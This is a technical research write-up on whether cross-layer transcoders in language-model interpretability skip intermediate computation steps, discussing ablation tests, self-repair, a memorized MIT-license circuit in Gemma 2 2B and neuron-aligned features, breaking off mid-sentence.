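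Thresholds make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose a later feature becomes active only when F exceeds 1.2. Cutting the handoff between amplifying layers lowers F from 1.5 to 1.0 and switches that feature off completely, although the second layer computed nothing new. Lange and colleagues' criterion for a multi-step circuit is whether breaking the handoff destroys the behavior, so this circuit would wrongly qualify. Measuring F and G as well as the behavior avoids this mistake.

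Cutting the direct route between two layers is also less conclusive when they are far apart. If layer 5 writes B and layer 12 computes C, each of the six layers in between may read B and pass on something derived from it. A route can pass through any combination of those layers, so there are $2^6 = 64$ routes from layer 5 to layer 12, and cutting the direct one leaves 63. If C survives a single cut, we can't conclude that the two layers work in parallel.

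### Why the usual checks can miss a shortcut

Researchers usually validate an attribution graph by switching off some of its features and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts. If the CLT skipped an intermediate feature, that feature isn't in the graph, so researchers won't think to switch it off.

How researchers insert the change into the model also matters. Writing a CLT feature into several layers can count its effect twice, as in the earlier example where 1.5 became 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which holds the changed MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, and the model recomputes its own MLP outputs only after that range. They hold attention patterns fixed throughout.

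Constrained patching overwrites the knock-on effects inside the range. Suppose the feature reads at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. The change may affect a feature at layer 3, but layers 4 and 5 can't respond because their outputs are already fixed. Iterative patching instead recalculates the CLT features inside the range as it goes. This keeps the knock-on effects, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors accumulate as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. And because the CLT calculates those effects, rather than the model, the test omits any step the CLT is missing.

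They also point out that patching experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, because with attention fixed, the patch repeats the arithmetic that gave the edge its weight. If the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, confirmation is guaranteed. Suppose a graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Inhibiting A will inhibit B "for free", so only the effects on C and the token test the graph. A shortcut circuit replaces this chain with a direct route, so there are fewer downstream effects to test.

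We can calculate what these checks would find on the Boolean network. One possible CLT has a lookup feature that writes e, g and i together on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). Another has the hand-built feature that writes only i, with separate features for e and g.

| Change on input (1, −1, 1, −1) | i in the network | i predicted by the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the lookup feature, patching layer 0 only | 0 | 0 |
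| Switch off the lookup feature, patching both layers | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the hand-built feature, patching layer 0 only | 1 | 0 |
| Switch off the hand-built feature, patching both layers | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the handoff of e | 0 | 1 |

The lookup feature passes both of its tests although its mechanism is wrong. In the first row, the patch removes e and g, and the network's own layer 1 then turns i off. The CLT also predicts that i turns off, but because the feature that wrote i is gone. The hand-built feature fails when the patch covers only layer 0, because the feature writes nothing there. When the patch covers both layers, it removes i directly, and the result matches the graph.

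The outcome can depend on the range. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues generally choose the range with the largest effect. For the hand-built feature, that choice would hide the error. They describe this validation as very coarse, since they also change groups of features together and mainly check the direction of the effects.

Comparing the effects across all the ranges can be more informative than picking the best one. For example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with DAG. In the graph, features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond, such as "say _A" and "say DAG". If the graph is right, the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" should level off before the range reaches layer 13 and shrink once it covers those later features, because they can then no longer respond. If "Analytics" instead wrote DAG directly into the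 last layers, extending the range over those layers should add to the effect.

### How well do CLT graphs predict ablations?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much every later feature changed relative to its original activation. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting with the layer where the ablated feature reads its input. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature in the graph, counting paths of every length. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if the graph ranked all the pairs correctly.

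A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which of their features influence each other. It is much weaker evidence about skipped steps, because both features in every pair come from the CLT, so an intermediate feature the CLT never learned can't lower the score. The measure also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and some of the agreement comes from direct edges that the method is almost certain to confirm.

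The faithfulness test mentioned earlier comes closer to revealing a skipped step. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement model. They did this by adding a random direction or a feature's encoder vector, or by altering an earlier feature. The test doesn't require the CLT to have a feature for the missing step.

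One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over later layers, in size even more than in direction. The researchers suspect the size errors arise because the local replacement model freezes the normalization factors. PLTs matched direction about as well as CLTs and had a lower squared error after one layer, but for the largest dictionaries their error grew slightly faster over later layers.

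A cosine similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a correct response to an ablation than it seems. Deleting e between the layers of the Boolean network changes the final stream by −1 in e and −1 in i. In the CLT with the shortcut, the same deletion changes it by −1 in e only. The cosine similarity between these changes is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the normalized squared error is 0.5, even though the CLT has missed the network's only dependence between layers. The changes are this similar because the residual stream carries the deletion forward in both systems. To the extent that the measurements on the 18-layer model also include the original change, a replacement could score well there without responding correctly. Comparing only what the later MLPs add would be a stricter test.

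The decay over several layers is worrying for long circuits, but its cause is unclear, since both missing steps and accumulated reconstruction errors would produce it. The similar results for PLTs suggest that cross-layer writes aren't the main source of the error. However, an average over all kinds of changes could easily hide a skipped step in a few circuits.

### Other components may compensate

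An ablation can have little effect on a model's answer even when the model normally relies on the ablated part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in the later layers of several models. The amount varied between attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer.

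In GPT-2 small, three heads help the model answer "Mary" when given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads make up most of the loss. Someone who ran only this ablation might conclude that the three heads hardly matter.

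Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking recovered the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they kept the backups at their original outputs, removing the main heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. When testing for a skipped step, one can likewise hold other components at their original values while removing B.

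Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backup components become active after an ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. They varied this signal between its normal value and its value for the opposite statement, rather than just deleting it. Of 81 later neurons and directions chosen for writing words such as "true" and "false", 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these opposed the signal. In their account, these 52 already oppose the signal in the intact model, and an ablation merely reduces that opposition.

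If a feature adds 1 to an answer's score while a counterweight subtracts 0.4, removing the feature takes away both contributions. The score falls by only 0.6, so the feature looks less important than it is. Because the response is proportional, Ahmad and colleagues could predict intermediate changes from three measured points. This suggests removing B in stages. In the Boolean example, setting e to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives i the same three values, while the shortcut predicts 1 each time. A counterweight would make the model's line less steep, but the line would be flat only if the counterweight cancelled the effect exactly.

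Their evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could reach behaved as counterweights, so some heads could still be the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe.

Measuring C itself avoids much of the problem, because a component after C can restore the answer but can't restore C in the layer that should have computed it. Cutting a handoff may also trigger less compensation than deleting a component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared the two for heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Selected backup heads contributed more after a full ablation, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Other heads, which normally suppress the token the model is about to produce, contributed more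 after the cut, so ablating a handoff can also change what other heads contribute.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. When they hid a layer's entire output from the next layer, the next layer often reinforced that output instead of opposing it, most strongly in the early layers. A large change in the second layer's output after a cut may therefore come from a missing correction rather than a missing step, so the experimenter should look specifically for the loss of C. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked this pattern, so a procedure that works on GPT-2 small may need more care on Llama or Gemma.

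### Unnatural activations and redundant routes

Changing B without changing A always creates a state that the model doesn't normally reach. In the Boolean network, e is never 0 when a is 1 and b is −1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions, including ones that use SAEs, push activations away from their natural distribution. If the model's answer becomes wrong after such a change, the reason might be unrelated to B.

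Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing activations with those from a similar prompt over setting them to zero, partly because replacement tends to keep the model closer to its usual states. Replacement also allows a more specific prediction. When researchers replaced Haiku's representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Random damage could easily have stopped it from answering Austin, but would probably not have produced California's capital.

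A successful swap can still mislead. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts, Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along chosen directions can work through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use, though Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens. It is worth both inserting and removing a feature, because insertion shows that the model can use it and removal is better evidence that the model needs it. One useful control is to remove something else that disturbs the model equally. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, and the real backups then ranked no better than chance.

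Large changes are harder to interpret than small ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measured effect of changing one component also includes its interactions with others, and that these interactions grow with the size of the change. They are negligible where the model responds almost linearly. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), deleting either e or g lowers i by 1, but deleting both also lowers i by only 1. Reducing either one by 0.1 lowers i by 0.1, and reducing both by 0.1 lowers i by 0.2. A small change therefore measures more cleanly how C depends on B near B's normal value, but it can't show what would happen without B.

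When a model has redundant routes to an answer, removing one may not change the answer. Suppose a two-step route through Texas adds 2 to the score for Austin, a direct route adds 1.5, and a rival answer scores 1. Removing the Texas step cuts Austin's lead from 2.5 to 0.5, but the model still answers Austin. The experimenter should therefore record the scores as well as the answer, and then remove both routes together.

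*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that changing one place at a time can't tell us whether two components interact. In 171 of its 185 cases, the mean squared difference between competing hypotheses about a connection was more than ten times larger on states where the researchers had changed both places than on states where they had changed only one.

### Interpreting the result

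The comparison between model and CLT has four possible outcomes.

| C in the model after removing B | C predicted by the CLT | Most direct reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The CLT skips the step from B to C | C may be B amplified, or the removal may have damaged another feature |
| Falls | Falls | The CLT includes a dependence on B | It may still rely on B by the wrong amount or along the wrong path |
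| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model doesn't need B for C on this prompt | Another component may have compensated, or the candidate may capture B poorly |
| Unchanged | Falls | The CLT depends on B where the model doesn't | The model may have compensated in a way the CLT can't |

Only the first outcome points to a shortcut circuit. It is convincing when a swap from another prompt moves C to the expected new value, a matched control leaves C unchanged, and a second cut rules out amplification. The third outcome is the weakest evidence, because almost any failure of the experiment also produces it.

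In practice, the model and the CLT will usually differ in degree. In the earlier example, 30% of the influence on "Austin" bypassed "Texas" in the model and 60% bypassed it in the CLT. Removing Texas should therefore reduce that influence by 70% in the model, if nothing compensates, while the CLT would predict a reduction of 40%. Detecting a gap of that size takes many prompts and an accurate candidate for the Texas feature. Removing a candidate that captures only half of the feature might reduce the influence in the model by just 35%, which is less than the CLT's 40%, so a CLT that skips steps would seem to overstate the role of Texas.

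## Does this happen in real language models?

No one has yet shown a transcoder skipping a known step in a trained language model, but several measurements are consistent with CLTs doing so. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues compared CLTs with PLTs on GPT-2 small and on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. They looked at where the active features are, which layers get credit in the attribution graphs, and how the graphs explain one memorized text. They call this evidence preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski later examined the weights of two open CLTs and found a pattern that is also consistent with CLTs skipping steps.

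### Active features pile up in the first layer

If early features can supply the outputs of later layers at almost no extra penalty, a CLT should have more active features in its early layers than in its late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer, and aimed for an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had a similar number in every layer.

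The PLTs served as a control. If layer 0 of GPT-2 were harder to describe than the other layers, the PLTs should also have needed more features there. Lange and colleagues trained all the PLTs together on one summed loss, as with a CLT, so the difference doesn't come from training each layer separately. The cross-layer decoders are therefore the likely cause.

But the control can't show whether those decoders skip computation or merge repeated features, because a PLT can do neither. Suppose layer 0 writes 12 features, and every later layer writes 4 new ones and repeats 8 old ones. A set of PLTs would have 12 active features in each layer. A CLT that merged the repeats and skipped nothing would have 12 in layer 0 and 4 in each later layer, so the PLTs would already have three times as many in the later layers.

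CLTs trained by other groups distribute their active features across layers differently. According to an appendix on distributed training in the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, the number of active features per layer generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lange and colleagues found the reverse for most of the model's depth. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B, discussed earlier, the number peaked in the middle layers. All three results show few active features in the last layers, but they differ in the early layers, so having many active features in the first layer is not a general property of CLTs.

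Dictionary size might explain part of the disagreement, since a shortage of features should favor early layers and the GPT-2 CLT had only 10,000 per layer. The sparsity method could matter too. The CLT with the crowded first layer used a sparsity penalty, while the method in the appendix keeps a fixed number of features for the whole model, and training determines how they are distributed across layers. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

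Lange and colleagues recommend comparing the L0 profiles of a CLT and a PLT as a first check for collapsed computation. The comparison takes little compute, and a layer should be examined further if its neurons are clearly active but the CLT has no active features there. The check is useless for CLTs that keep the same number of features in every layer, because their profile is flat regardless of what their features write. The researchers in the joint report usually applied TopK this way.

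### Attribution graphs credit the first two layers

An L0 profile counts active features but does not measure how much they matter, so for Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues measured how much each layer's features contribute to the model's most likely next token. They built attribution graphs with a CLT from Hanna and Piotrowski and with PLTs from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries. The prompts were an equal mix of memorized texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet. The paper gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in the caption of the resulting plot.

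For each layer $n$, they calculated the share of the positive edge weight that comes from layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{n} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l=0}^{25} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}$$

Here $E_l$ is the set of positive edges that start from features in layer $l$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. With the PLTs, the share grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

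Merging could also produce this contrast. If all 26 layers write a feature with equal strength, the PLT graph credits each layer with 1/26 of the effect, so the curve is a straight line. The CLT graph has one feature that reads at layer 0 and writes to all 26 layers, and the formula credits the whole effect to layer 0.

Counting only positive edges can also exaggerate the role of early layers. If early features add 10 to a token's score and subtract 9, and a late feature adds 2, the formula gives the early layers 10/12 (83%) of the credit, although they supply only a third of the net effect. Cancellation on this scale is plausible in a CLT with shortcuts, since the lookup features in the Boolean network also canceled one another on false inputs. So a high share for the early layers may partly reflect cancellation among the CLT's features.

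But merging alone probably doesn't explain why the first two layers get "nearly all" of the credit. A CLT that only merged duplicates would still need a new feature wherever the model first computes something, and the credit for that feature would stay at that layer. The first two layers would get nearly all of the credit only if Gemma computed almost everything it needs to predict the next token in layers 0 and 1. That seems unlikely for a 26-layer model, although some of the prompts may have been that easy.

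A third possibility is that many of the early features explain very little. In the CLT graph that Lange and colleagues examined most closely, the important features in layers 0 and 1 either identified a token or were active all the time. A feature that is active on every token works much like a constant offset, so it can add a lot to the predicted token's score without helping to explain why the model chose that token on a given prompt. Recomputing the curve without such features would be useful.

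CLTs don't always attribute later layers' outputs mainly to the first layers, at least outside language. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs on the 12-layer image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured what share of each layer's reconstructed MLP output came from its own features and from those of each earlier layer, counting opposing contributions as negative. For the tokens that represent image patches, each layer's own features supplied most of its output, while many layers contributed to the output for the extra token that summarizes the whole image.

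This measures cross-layer writing more directly than the share of credit for the final token does, and it could be applied to the CLTs for GPT-2 or Gemma. The comparison with language models is loose, though, because two of the three kinds of CLT that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained keep 128 features active in every layer. Late layers can therefore use their own features at no extra penalty, which reduces the pressure during training to shift their computation to earlier layers.

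### Two explanations of one license

The most concrete evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, which has memorized the MIT license, a short legal text included with much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts " sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues asked how it does this.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features combine to produce the answer. One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they favor "sell", the present-tense form.

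Lange and colleagues checked whether the verb-list features are specific to this license. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. When they steered the features at a strength of −0.7, Gemma predicted " selling" instead of " sell". They also wrote a fictional license with its own list of verbs. The same features were active on it, and steering them changed the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

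They then looked for a counterpart in the CLT and found none. The CLT graph does have one feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in the license's list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1.

| | PLT graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the "sell" features | Features for the phrase "and/or" and for software licenses, plus some direct edges from the license's own words | Mainly features in layers 0 and 1 |
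| Features for lists of present-tense verbs | Yes, in late layers | None found |
| How the model seems to work | General grammar, with a small correction for this text | Lookup of a memorized text |

Someone who used only the PLTs would conclude that Gemma processes the license much as it processes any other text, with a few memorized connections to get from a plausible next word to the exact one, whereas someone who used only the CLT would conclude that it recognizes the words and recites what comes next. If half of the verbs in the license were replaced, general grammar should still lead the model to expect another present-tense verb, but a pure lookup would give it no basis for a prediction.

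The two graphs have to account for the same MLP outputs. If the MLP in layer 22 writes something that favors present-tense verbs, the CLT must write it too or leave it to an error node. So a CLT with no verb-list feature can still favor such verbs, but it attributes the effect to something else, probably to features for individual words.

The missing feature may also not be a skipped step. In the PLT graph, the verb-list features connect directly to the embeddings of the verbs, as well as to some features for software and law. A path from a verb to the output through a verb-list feature has one feature in the middle, as does a path in the CLT graph through a feature for that verb. In this part of the circuit, the CLT has replaced a detector for lists with separate contributions from single words, and the number of hops may be the same.

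The other half of the circuit is a better candidate for a shortcut. In the PLT graph, intermediate features for the phrase "and/or" and for the context of a software license drive the features for "sell". In the CLT graph, the "sell" feature depends mainly on the first two layers. If the PLT graph is right, the CLT has left out features that Gemma computes and uses.

### Could the CLT be right about the license?

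Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may really retrieve the license by a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is correct and the PLTs show intermediate structure that isn't there. A PLT is prone to this error because it needs an active feature in every layer where the MLP's output varies. If the MLP in layer 22 retrieved a piece of memorized text, the PLT would have to represent that text with the features it had, and the closest match might be a general feature for verbs.

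The tests of the verb-list features count against this explanation. The invented license is the strongest test, because Gemma can't have memorized it and the features were still active. Gemma therefore seems to have some general way of continuing a list of verbs. It may not rely on this for the real license, though, because a memorized route might be enough.

The steering experiment is weaker evidence on this question than it appears. Lange and colleagues steered one feature in layer 22 and one in layer 25, which is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, so no later MLP reads its output. Pushing the residual stream away from present-tense verbs at that point should make " sell" less likely however the model arrived at it. The experiment shows that these directions control the tense of the prediction, but it does not show what normally produces them.

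The result of 11 out of 20 is also modest. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The features respond to something more general than the MIT license, as the argument requires, but they miss many lists of present-tense verbs.

A reader raised a different objection, that the CLT may simply lack this one feature, as any dictionary of limited size lacks many. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, and that the training loss encourages CLTs to leave out such intermediate features. The loss does encourage this, for the reasons given earlier, but one missing feature isn't enough to show that the loss was responsible. That would require evidence that CLTs lack intermediate features more often than other features that are equally common and equally hard to learn.

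Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes training dictionaries twice on a small four-layer language model, changing only the random starting values. The researchers matched each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other. The average similarity was 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs, where 1 would mean that every feature had an exact match. If Gemma behaves like that model, a second CLT might well contain a verb-list feature that the first one lacks, or vice versa. The researchers are unsure how much weight to give these similarities, because a network may have several equally good decompositions.

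The two dictionaries for Gemma differ in more than their decoders. Lange and colleagues trained the GPT-2 CLT and PLTs themselves under matched conditions, but for Gemma they compared a CLT from one team with PLTs from another. Public CLTs vary a great deal even within one release, and those that *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) took from a single source have between 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Some of the disagreement about the license may come from such differences, and a matched pair of dictionaries for Gemma would remove that doubt.

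The CLT's account is also less trustworthy because the license is a memorized text, and Lange's group found that CLTs fail on such texts. The group also reports that results that looked robust with PLTs often failed to appear with CLTs, and that steering with CLT features was often harder than expected. These problems led them to start the project. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that they didn't pick the license because it was the only case that worked.

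Gemma probably uses some general grammar on the license, and the CLT graph probably understates it, though this judgment is about only one prompt. An ablation that hides the "and/or" and license features from the later layers would test it without relying on the circuit found with either dictionary.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the weights to see which transcoder features correspond to individual neurons in the MLP. Most of their study concerns PLTs, but its results matter here because they led to a test on CLTs.

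The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} x, \qquad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} x$$

The function $\sigma$ resembles a smooth ReLU. When a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one input direction, which is $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ if the activation is positive and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ if it is negative. Each neuron therefore acts like two features, each with something like an encoder and a decoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, to those of the same neuron.

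In a transcoder about two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the features but 64% of the activations. They make up a much smaller share of active features in most early layers. Their activity closely follows that of the matching neurons, although the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked which features respond to changes as the MLP does. At a given input, the Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum over its active features,

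$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{T}$$

where $e_f$ is the feature's encoder and $d_f$ its decoder. Each term says that a small push along $e_f$ moves the output along $d_f$. Because the Jacobian is a sum, one can calculate it for some of the features and leave out the rest. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's Jacobian. All the other features together reached only about 0.05.

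No transcoder could score 1 on this test, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce every direction in which an MLP responds. But in late layers, the MLP's own neurons, limited to the same number of active units, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and achieved most of the best possible score. The features that don't copy neurons thus help a transcoder match the MLP's outputs, but they add almost nothing to how well it matches the MLP's responses to small changes.

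Some of these other features are easy to interpret. The researchers looked for features that detect particular pairs of words, such as "social security". For 76% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair. This was true of almost none of the model's neurons. A dictionary can therefore contain a clear feature for a specific combination even when the MLP has no neuron dedicated to it. The lookup features in the Boolean network are of this kind.

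Two more results make the features that don't copy neurons look arbitrary, though both depend on the type of transcoder. In TopK transcoders, most of the features that reappeared when training was repeated from different random values were neuron features, and the remaining features tended to stay close to their random starting directions. Both patterns were less clear in JumpReLU transcoders. About 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features are, which matters because Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs use JumpReLU.

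Evidence from an ablation in Llama 3.1 8B is also mixed. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing their output lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%. Removing only the 63 features that closely match a neuron lowered it to 75%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63, so the 24 do carry part of the signal when the others are gone, even though they don't closely match a neuron.

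### Do cross-layer writes correspond to anything in the model?

The test on CLTs covers two public ones, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 and 16,384 features per layer. For each feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of its writing goes to later layers:

$$\text{CLDR} = \frac{\sum_{L' > L} \|W_{\text{dec}}^{L \to L'}\|^2}{\sum_{L' \ge L} \|W_{\text{dec}}^{L \to L'}\|^2}$$

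Here $L$ is the layer where the feature reads, and the norms are those of its decoder vectors. The cross-layer decoder ratio (CLDR) is 0 for a feature that writes only to its own layer, as in a PLT, and 3/4 for a feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and three later ones. They compared the CLDR with the similarity between the feature's encoder and the closest neuron in layer $L$.

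The two were negatively correlated in every layer they plotted, with coefficients from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that resemble no neuron usually had a ratio above 0.8, which is roughly what a feature would have if it wrote equally to every layer it can reach. For a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, that ratio would be 0.88. The late layers also had a distinct group of features that do resemble neurons, with ratios around 0.5. So features that resemble neurons in the layer they read from tend to write more locally.

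Shabalin and Piotrowski take this and their Jacobian results as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the model's computation. It fits the attribution results for Gemma. In graphs made with the Gemma CLT, only 10% to 17% of the nodes in the first third of the layers were neuron features, compared with 43% to 49% in the last third. If the first two layers get nearly all of the credit, it goes to the part of the CLT that least resembles the model's neurons. However, PLTs also have few neuron features in their early layers, so this pattern isn't unique to CLTs.

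Shortcuts would produce this correlation. One example is the CLT that copies the Boolean network's neurons e, f, g and h and adds the four hand-built shortcut features. Each copy has a similarity of 1 to a neuron and a ratio of 0. Each shortcut feature has a ratio of 1, because it writes only to the next layer, and a similarity of 0.71 to the closest neuron. The correlation across these eight features is exactly −1.

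But harmless merging, which skips no computation, would also produce a negative correlation. Suppose three layers work in parallel on one concept, with one neuron in each, and the three neurons read unrelated directions. A CLT feature that merges them would read a mixture of the three directions, with a similarity of about 0.58 to each. If it wrote equally to the three layers, its ratio would be 2/3. A concept that only one neuron computes would again give a similarity of 1 and a ratio of 0, so similarity would be lower where the ratio is higher.

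The example also shows that the threshold for neuron features does little to rule out shortcuts. The encoder of a hand-built shortcut feature has a similarity of 0.71 to a neuron, just above the threshold of 0.7. Even a feature that copies a neuron perfectly could skip steps if it also wrote into later layers something that the model computes there from other features. In the late layers of the two CLTs, about half of what even the neuron-like features write goes to later layers, by this measure.

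Shabalin and Piotrowski link cross-layer writes to the Jacobian mismatch only indirectly. They found that unaligned features match the MLP's Jacobian poorly in PLTs and write across layers in CLTs, but they did not measure whether those cross-layer writes respond wrongly when something changes between the layers. They acknowledge that they studied only two narrow CLTs, ran no interventions, and drew no conclusion about whether the unaligned features are faithful. Their study makes it more likely that many cross-layer writes have no counterpart in the model, but it doesn't identify any intermediate feature that a CLT left out.

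## Do per-layer transcoders or changed training avoid the problem?

PLTs are less likely than CLTs to learn shortcuts, but they can still learn them. Researchers have proposed several changes to CLT training, and some should help in principle. Nobody has yet shown that any of them makes a CLT recover a step it would otherwise skip.

### What a PLT can still skip

In the Boolean network, a PLT's layer-1 features could read the original inputs a to d, which are still in the residual stream, instead of e to h. The four hand-built shortcut features would work as well there as in layer 0, and the path from the inputs to i would still have only one hop.

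| Layer-1 features in the PLT | What they read | Active features per input | Predicted i after deleting e on (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the neuron i | e, f, g, h | 0.25 | 0 (correct) |
| Four shortcut features | a, b, c, d | 0.25 | 1 (wrong) |

Both versions reconstruct the layer perfectly. They also have the same sparsity penalty, since in each version one feature at a time is active on the true inputs and writes i with strength 1. The shortcut uses four dictionary features instead of one, which matters little if there are plenty to spare.

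The per-layer transcoder in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* read only e through h, so it found the real step. That step may have been easier to learn because a feature reading e through h reduces the error on all four true inputs, while a shortcut feature reduces it on only one. But this result comes from a single tiny network, and the training objective did not require it.

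A PLT's advantage is that it gains nothing by skipping intermediate computation. On this network, a CLT can use 0.25 fewer active features per input by leaving layer 1 empty, while a PLT needs the same number whichever inputs it reads. In a language model, a PLT feature that promotes "Austin" could still read Dallas from the residual stream and ignore Texas, but the sparsity penalty wouldn't specifically encourage this.

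A PLT's features can also be inaccurate within a single layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests dictionaries on a model whose true features are known. Its transcoder had a normalized squared error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. The test compares individual vectors and doesn't look for missing steps, but it again shows that a transcoder can have a small reconstruction error and still learn inaccurate features.

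### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

Olah's absolute-value experiment shows that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even with only one layer and no step to skip. The model uses two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, to compute the absolute value of each number in a list independently. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty recovers the two neurons for each number almost exactly. With an ordinary L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's activation, the transcoder also tends to learn duplicate features.

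Olah then added one input that recurs throughout the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and writes the whole answer:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, if $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 on $p$ and writes 1 for each of the first three numbers. It is inactive whenever those three numbers add up to 2 or less, as they do in nearly all the random inputs. The model has no special mechanism for $p$, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model did not.

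The memorizing feature reduces the sparsity penalty. On $p$, the true solution has three active features, each writing with strength 1. With the illustrative settings used earlier, they add about 3 × 0.76 = 2.28 to the penalty. The memorizing feature writes all three values at once, with a norm of $\sqrt{3}$, and adds only 0.94. The average reduction is therefore about 1.35 times the sparsity weight times the share of training inputs that are copies of $p$. This agrees with Olah's experiments varying repetition and sparsity, in which memorization depended on the product of the two and neither was enough alone.

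To measure memorization, he compared what each feature $f$ writes on $p$, called $y_f(p)$, with what a feature for a single number could explain:

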